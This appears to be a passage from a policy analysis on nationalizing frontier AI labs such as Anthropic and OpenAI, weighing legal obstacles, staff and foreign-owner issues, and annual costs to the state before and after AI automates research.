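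His comparison with weapons has a precedent. In 1946 Congress gave a civilian commission ownership of all the country's uranium and plutonium fit for bombs. Congress later wanted a nuclear industry, so it let private companies build reactors in 1954 and own nuclear fuel in 1964, while the government kept the weapons.

Some readers thought Ackerman was proposing a bailout. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he answers that the owners "should get nothing" and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. He had explained the method a year earlier in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in Forever Wars. When the companies asked for help, the government would set contract prices barely above confiscation, and a friendlier Supreme Court might discard the steel ruling.

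The plan has two legal problems. The Act's regulations normally let a company refuse an order from a buyer who won't meet its usual terms of payment, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The steel ruling concerns who may seize property. If the Court discarded it, the president might be able to seize a lab without Congress, but the Fifth Amendment would still require payment. A reader reminded Ackerman that France had paid heavily for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. France's constitutional court had rejected the first compensation terms as too low. Confiscation would also hurt people other than Ackerman's oligarchs, since index funds now hold Anthropic's shares.

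In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose nationalizing the companies only after they fail. They think failure is likely because models lose their value within months and Chinese developers give away products that are nearly as good. They would split each company in two, turning its research division into a national laboratory under Congress and its data centers into regulated utilities that charge fees. The public would get open models without advertising, and the country would waste less computing on rival training runs.

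Since Schneier and Sanders wrote, investors have moved in the opposite direction on Anthropic. The argument fits OpenAI better, because its sales barely grew between September and November. A commenter on Schneier's blog objected that the current administration would use a public lab to control people. Schneier and Sanders rely on "democratic oversight" to prevent that, but Congress and the president would run the lab and decide how independent it was.

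### The case against

Adam Thierer makes the market argument against nationalization in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He opposes both full ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalization, and government shareholdings and profit-sharing deals, which he calls "soft." He thinks competition is how people find out which ideas work, and that government owners would decide on political grounds which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He would rather deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and general regulations.

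The telephone is a fair example for his side. The Post Office ran the country's telephone lines for a year from August 1918, and charges rose before Congress ended the experiment. But none of the proposals above would fully replace competition between AI labs. If the state took over OpenAI and Anthropic, Google and xAI would remain.

Thierer's alternatives also address some reasons for nationalization better than others. A tax can share the wealth without nationalizing a company, but it does nothing about Ackerman's worry that a private firm might build something catastrophic. A rule might prevent that if officials could enforce it. The June order showed that officials can get a released model withdrawn within days, but they have a much harder time seeing what a lab is training.

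Mike Masnick asks in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) how the government would keep the public from being left with the losses if AI shares fell. He was writing about the smaller stakes that the Trump administration wanted. If the government owned the companies outright, it couldn't protect the public from those losses. Taxpayers who owned Anthropic on the day it went public would have lost more than $250 billion between late morning and the close.

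### Staff, and owners abroad

Nationalizing an AI company differs from nationalizing a railroad because researchers can leave. jhallard, a former technical worker at one of the labs, argues in the blog post *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that the knowledge of a handful of people keeps a lab at the frontier. Many of them are already rich, care about the lab's mission, and live in California, which doesn't enforce noncompete agreements.

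The post describes a scenario in which a government puts increasing pressure on Anthropic. First it gets the existing model on its own terms, and the company recovers. Then it forces the lab to retrain a model without its refusals. Employees stop working late, a few senior safety researchers resign, and investors start to worry that the state may take what they are paying for. The lab can no longer raise enough money for its computing contracts, so the government guarantees them and demands board seats. By the time the government has control, the best models are being made elsewhere.

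The first step resembles what happened in 2026, and Anthropic did recover. The rest is invented, as jhallard says, but the mechanism is believable. Low pay would make the problem worse. Schneier and Sanders want civil service salaries, which for most federal specialists are capped just below $200,000, and accept that unhappy employees will leave, while Meta has offered researchers tens of millions of dollars. The government could avoid the problem by hiring a contractor to run the lab, as it does at Los Alamos, because the contractor's employees are not civil servants. But it would then be paying close to market salaries.

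The Fifth Amendment protects foreign shareholders' property in the United States. Singapore's two state funds could also use the US–Singapore trade agreement, which lets investors take a government to arbitration and requires compensation that ignores any fall in the shares' value caused by news of the coming takeover. Qatar and Abu Dhabi have no such treaty with the United States, but they could stop investing in other American companies.

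Property abroad is harder for a government to take. Congress can't simply pass a law to seize OpenAI's planned data center in Abu Dhabi. Just before France nationalized the bank Paribas, friendly foreign investors gained control of its Swiss subsidiary, and the French state never got it.

### Would a nationalized lab still have customers?

State ownership doesn't have to mean state funding.

| | Customers pay most of the costs | Government pays most of the costs |
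|---|---|---|
| Private owners | Anthropic | Lockheed Martin |
| State owner | Tennessee Valley Authority | Los Alamos |

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, sells more than $12 billion of electricity a year and covers its costs from those sales. General Motors kept selling cars while the government owned most of it. A state-owned Anthropic could likewise keep selling Claude and pay for its research from the proceeds, and Schneier and Sanders want roughly this arrangement for the data centers. The government would then have spent trillions to change the lab's owner, and the lab would depend on revenue from customers as much as before.

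If the government took over a lab for security reasons, believing as Ackerman does that the newest models are too dangerous for the public, it would be unlikely to sell subscriptions to them. The lab would lose its income but still have to pay for its computing contracts, and Congress would have to cover the shortfall every year.

Foreign customers might leave in either case. Many governments have kept Huawei, a Chinese company that says its employees own it, out of their phone networks because they suspect that Beijing could give it orders. If Washington owned an American lab, foreign governments would know that it could give the lab orders.

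## What it would cost a state to fund one lab, before and after AI automates research

The third-quarter accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI show roughly how much taxpayers would have to pay each year to fund a lab that had stopped selling to the public. The accounts are less useful for estimating the cost once AI systems do most of the work of designing new AI systems, because economists disagree about whether that would lower it.

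### The whole bill

Revenue plus operating loss came to $17.5 billion at Anthropic and $20.9 billion at OpenAI in the third quarter. Four such quarters would cost about $70 billion for Anthropic and $84 billion for OpenAI.

Anthropic's total includes the donation charge and $1.07 billion of stock pay, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026), while OpenAI's leaves out its $2.6 billion of stock pay. A state could leave out the donations but should count the stock pay, because employees accept shares in the hope of selling them at a profit, and a lab with no customers would probably have to offer cash instead.

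| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue plus operating loss | $17.5 billion | $20.9 billion |
| With stock pay, without donations | $15.6 billion | $23.5 billion |
| The second line over a full year | $62 billion | $94 billion |

Multiplying by four also assumes that spending stays flat. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) found that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and now spends almost $40 billion a year. An official who asked Congress for $40 billion today, for a budget starting in a year, could face a bill of $160 billion by then.

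Some of the computing might get cheaper. About half of Anthropic's third-quarter computing came from short-term rentals, which it plans to replace with cheaper long-term capacity, according to Dina (2026), *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. If the rentals cost 50% more than long-term capacity, which is a guess, the switch would save about $7 billion a year.

### A lab with no customers

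A government that wanted only the research would save the cost of serving customers, but at Anthropic that is less than half of computing costs. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion, or 40% of the total, on serving customers. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports newer figures from the company's own filing. Computing cost Anthropic $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and the company estimated that less than a third of that went to serving Claude's customers.

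If the same share held in the third quarter, serving took at most $3.3 billion of the $9.9 billion computing bill, leaving at least $6.6 billion for research. Staff cost another $1.7 billion. A lab that paid only for research computing and its present staff would therefore spend at least $8.3 billion a quarter, or about $33 billion a year.

That estimate is lean because it excludes the $3.9 billion Anthropic spent in the quarter on things other than computing, staff and donations. Some of this presumably goes to marketing and to the cloud companies that resell Claude, and would end if the lab had no customers. Some must go to buildings, security and lawyers. If all of this spending continued, the research-only lab would cost about $49 billion a year.

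The share of computing used to serve customers could also have risen over the summer, since Anthropic may have rented the extra capacity to keep up with demand. If customers used half of all computing in the third quarter, the lean figure falls to about $27 billion.

A bigger problem with the $33 billion is that, even without customers, Anthropic would still owe the $70.7 billion of commitments that fall due in the twelve months after September 30. A state that wanted the cheaper version of the lab would have to sublet the spare capacity or persuade suppliers to cancel the commitments. Subletting would probably work while chips are scarce, but much less well in a slump, which might be why the state stepped in.

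OpenAI has not published a comparable split. If it spent in the same proportions as Anthropic, its research-only cost would be between $40 billion and $58 billion a year. That may be too high, because ChatGPT has many free users and serving them takes a lot of computing. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026. That is 60% of its yearly costs at the current rate, close to Anthropic's 57%, so the two companies at least seem to divide their budgets similarly.

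A lab slightly behind the frontier costs far less. According to Epoch AI, Zhipu, the Beijing developer in which three Chinese cities invested, had expenses of $312 million in the first half of 2025, including $183 million for research computing and only $9 million for serving customers. Zhipu was therefore already close to being a research-only lab, with expenses of about $0.6 billion a year.

### Against the federal budget

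Congress gives the Pentagon roughly $140 billion a year for research and development, the Department of Energy about $50 billion in total, and the National Science Foundation about $9 billion. NASA's budget peaked in 1966 at $5.9 billion, about $60 billion in today's dollars, and the Apollo program took about half of it.

| Yearly budget | Research-only Anthropic, $33–49 billion | All of Anthropic, $70 billion | All of OpenAI, $84 billion |
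|---|---|---|---|
| Defense research, $140 billion | 24–35% | 50% | 60% |
| Energy Department, $50 billion | 66–98% | 140% | 168% |
| National Science Foundation, $9 billion | 4–5 times | 8 times | 9 times |
| NASA in 1966, $60 billion | 55–82% | 117% | 140% |

Berg and Ho's Apollo figure of $244 billion a year scales NASA's peak spending to today's GDP, while adjusting only for prices gives $60 billion. The GDP-scaled figure is the better guide to how much a determined country could spend, and the price-adjusted figure is the better guide to how much work the money bought.

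None of these budgets has room for a lab. Defense research money pays for aircraft, missiles and satellites, and around half of the Energy Department's money goes to nuclear weapons. Funding one research-only lab would be close to creating a second Energy Department for the benefit of a single company, and that company's rivals would complain. But the sum is less than 1% of federal spending, so the United States could certainly afford it if Congress saw a reason to. Britain would find it much harder, because its government spends about £20 billion (around $27 billion) a year on all research.

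At the other end, the National Science Foundation's budget would pay for about fourteen labs the size of Zhipu.

### How far automation has got

Anthropic openly wants AI to do its research. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a plan for "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and notes the company's warning that it will otherwise lose to rivals. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the trend could lead to a system that designs its own successor, "given enough compute", but that the company has not reached this point.

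Rijo reports that the amended filing from November warns that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

Outsiders have trouble checking this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the question with unusual access. But according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and both organizations were quite unsure how to interpret what they saw.

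### The case for a smaller bill

Better algorithms let a lab train an equally good model with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that the computing needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $600 million to train today would cost $100 million next year and about $17 million the year after.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and Kaplan says public estimates have typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, added that many of the runs used far fewer, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*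 (2026).

A run of that size would take about a week on Solstice, the machine planned at Argonne. A week there would be worth about $50 million, which is under 1% of what Anthropic spends on research computing in a quarter. So a state could easily pay for the final training run of a frontier model.

Cheaper training runs can't cut the budget much because, by the same arithmetic, even twenty runs of that size in a quarter would use only 15% of the research computing. The rest goes to work such as testing ideas that mostly fail, generating training data and the later stages of training, in which a model practices tasks. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

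Past spending also gives reason to doubt that automating research would save money. Every year, algorithms became several times more efficient, yet Anthropic's computing bill quadrupled. Labs have used the efficiency gains to try more things. Competition explains much of this, so a state with no rival might behave differently.

The other hoped-for saving would come from replacing staff with AI. Anthropic's whole staff cost $6.8 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, about a fifth of the lean research-only budget. If AI replaced every employee at no cost, about four fifths of that budget would remain.

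AI systems that do research also cost money, because they run on the same chips. AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That share of the third-quarter bill would be about $3 billion a year, nearly half of what the company spends on people. It's unclear whether the figure counts only the computing that runs the AI agents or also the experiments they launch.

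### Can AI labor replace computing?

A large saving is therefore possible only if plentiful AI labor lets a lab run fewer experiments. A thousand brilliant researchers might think harder about each idea and test a tenth as many, or a shortage of chips might still limit their work.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It measures how readily a lab can use more of one input and less of the other. If C is computing and L is research labor, a standard formula for research output is:

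output = [a × C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where *a* is the weight on computing. Suppose the weights are equal and AI multiplies labor by ten while a state cuts the computing in half. If σ is 2, output rises to about 3.7 times what it was. If σ is close to zero, the scarcer input sets the limit, as with drivers and trucks, and output falls by half despite all the extra labor. A state could fund the first kind of lab quite cheaply.

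Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on four labs between 2014 and 2024. Their estimates depend on the model: computing and labor are strong substitutes in the baseline, but σ is about zero in the alternative, meaning the two can hardly replace each other.

The two models measure computing differently. The baseline counts all of a lab's research computing. The alternative counts how many near-full-size experiments a lab has enough computing to run, on the theory that a trick that works on a small AI model may fail on a big one. That number rose much more slowly than the stock of chips, because frontier AI models kept getting bigger.

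Whitfill and Wu warn that their measures of computing and wages are weak. Their data also cover only human labor. Nobody has data on a lab with a million AI researchers, so applying either estimate to one means extrapolating well beyond the range it came from.

Kaplan's disclosure gives some reason to favor the baseline. The alternative model depends on estimates of the size of frontier training runs. If outsiders overestimated Claude's, they also underestimated how many full-size experiments Anthropic could run, which would make a σ of zero less convincing. But this is one lab's statement about its 2026 models, and the study covers earlier years and three other companies, so the disclosure is only weak evidence.

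*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a later review, finds mixed evidence on whether computing would limit progress. It cites estimates that each doubling of research effort has led to between 1.2 and 1.9 doublings in software efficiency. If computing isn't a limit, any figure above one means that each round of improvement supplies enough extra AI labor to speed up the next, so a state could get accelerating progress from a fixed budget. The review finds that progress probably wouldn't accelerate this way if experiments need proportionally more computing as models grow, and that nobody knows whether they do.

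Some models count only part of the compute a lab needs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses "compute" to mean only the chips that run automated researchers, and acknowledges that it does not cover shortages for experiments or training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats all three uses, along with human labor, as separate possible bottlenecks. That seems the better starting point for a budget, because a state would have to pay for all four.

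### Three budgets for an automated lab

The estimates start from the lean version of Anthropic, which would spend $26 billion a year on research computing and $7 billion on staff. The cost to the state differs greatly under three sets of assumptions.

In the fixed-goal case, the state wants the lab to keep producing as much research as it does today and no more. This case assumes that AI labor easily replaces computing and that experiments become six times cheaper within a year. The second assumption stretches Ho and colleagues' figure, which describes training. The lab keeps a quarter of its staff and triples the computing that runs its AI researchers. Experiments then cost about $4 billion a year, AI researchers $9.5 billion and people under $2 billion, or about $15 billion in total.

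In this scenario, experiments need as much computing as before, but the state buys no more chips. The lab again keeps a quarter of its staff, and its AI researchers share the existing machines. This costs about $28 billion.

In a race, the lab has to keep up with rivals whose computing budgets keep growing fourfold a year, and AI labor cannot replace chips. The lab keeps all its staff, but they are a minor cost by then.

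| Assumptions | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | $15 billion | $15 billion or less | $15 billion or less |
| Fixed number of chips | $28 billion | $28 billion | $28 billion |
| Race, computing budget doubles yearly | $60 billion | $112 billion | $218 billion |
| Race, computing budget quadruples yearly | $112 billion | $429 billion | $1.7 trillion |

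Either the United States or a group of European countries could fund the lab with a fixed goal indefinitely. But competitors could also run experiments at the lower cost, and they would use them to move ahead. This budget makes sense for a state that wants a strong model for its own purposes and doesn't mind being second, or for a world in which governments have limited how far any lab can advance.

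With a fixed number of chips, the lab costs about as much each year as Apollo did at its peak. Washington could sustain that spending for as long as it treated the lab as a national priority, which in Apollo's case was less than a decade. If a fourfold annual rise in computing multiplies a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, the lab has been advancing by a factor of 24 a year. Without more chips, that would slow to a factor of six, a little over half the pace on the logarithmic scale that usually fits AI progress. The loss would be larger if the lab needs more chips to find better algorithms.

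If a lab's spending quadrupled every year, no state could fund it past the first or second year. The first year would take nearly as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project did at its peak. By the third, the lab would spend more than the whole industry now invests in AI, which Epoch AI puts at close to $1 trillion a year. Private labs couldn't keep that up either, so growth has to slow. If spending doubled each year instead, the United States could fund one lab for three years, and by the end the lab would take close to the share of GDP that Apollo did.

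The slower race looks most likely of these, since no leading company has yet chosen to spend less after an algorithmic gain. In that case, a state would do best to enter late, once AI can do research well, and to plan for two or three very expensive years.

### Keeping the best models inside

A lab that sells its best model doesn't need a state to pay for the next one. Lenders and suppliers are still willing to take on the financial risk because they expect customers to pay in the end. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on Anthropic's growth. Suppliers also provide the kind of guarantee that OpenAI once mentioned wanting from the government. Broadcom, for example, has agreed to absorb losses on a $63 billion chip lease if Anthropic defaults.

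That could change if labs stopped releasing their strongest systems. Kaplan's charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic has not released, and 凤凰网 describes the November one as markedly better than Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model on sale. OpenAI also has an unreleased November model. These models may just not be out yet, but a lab could have lasting reasons to withhold one. Rivals can learn from its answers, criminals could misuse it, officials might forbid its release, or it might be worth more for the lab's own research than as a product.

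Giving up all customers would be a bad trade at current revenue and costs. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $17 billion from customers and spent at most $3.3 billion on serving them, so it earned at least $5 for each dollar spent on serving. Ending sales would give its researchers up to 50% more computing but remove almost all of the company's income.

A lab that keeps its newest model for itself can still earn some revenue by selling its previous one. That revenue lasts until a competitor sells a better model, which can take a few months.

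Anthropic could go without customers for a little over three years at best. Its cash and available credit, with the money it has raised since September, come to about $264 billion, set against the first year's commitments and $7 billion for staff. The money would run out sooner if the commitments rise or the lenders withdraw. OpenAI is in a weaker position, since the $30 billion it is now raising would fund a research-only version of the company for six to nine months.

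After that, somebody would have to pay for a product that nobody outside can buy. Shareholders might pay for a while, hoping for a much bigger payoff later. A state is the more natural buyer because it could use the model for defense or science and has no need to resell it.

A state in that position would struggle to tell what it was paying for, since there would be no sales to show whether the models were any good. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee it and how they use their computing power. A government auditor would want roughly the same figures. METR's experience suggests that the auditor's right to see them should be in the contract before the first payment.
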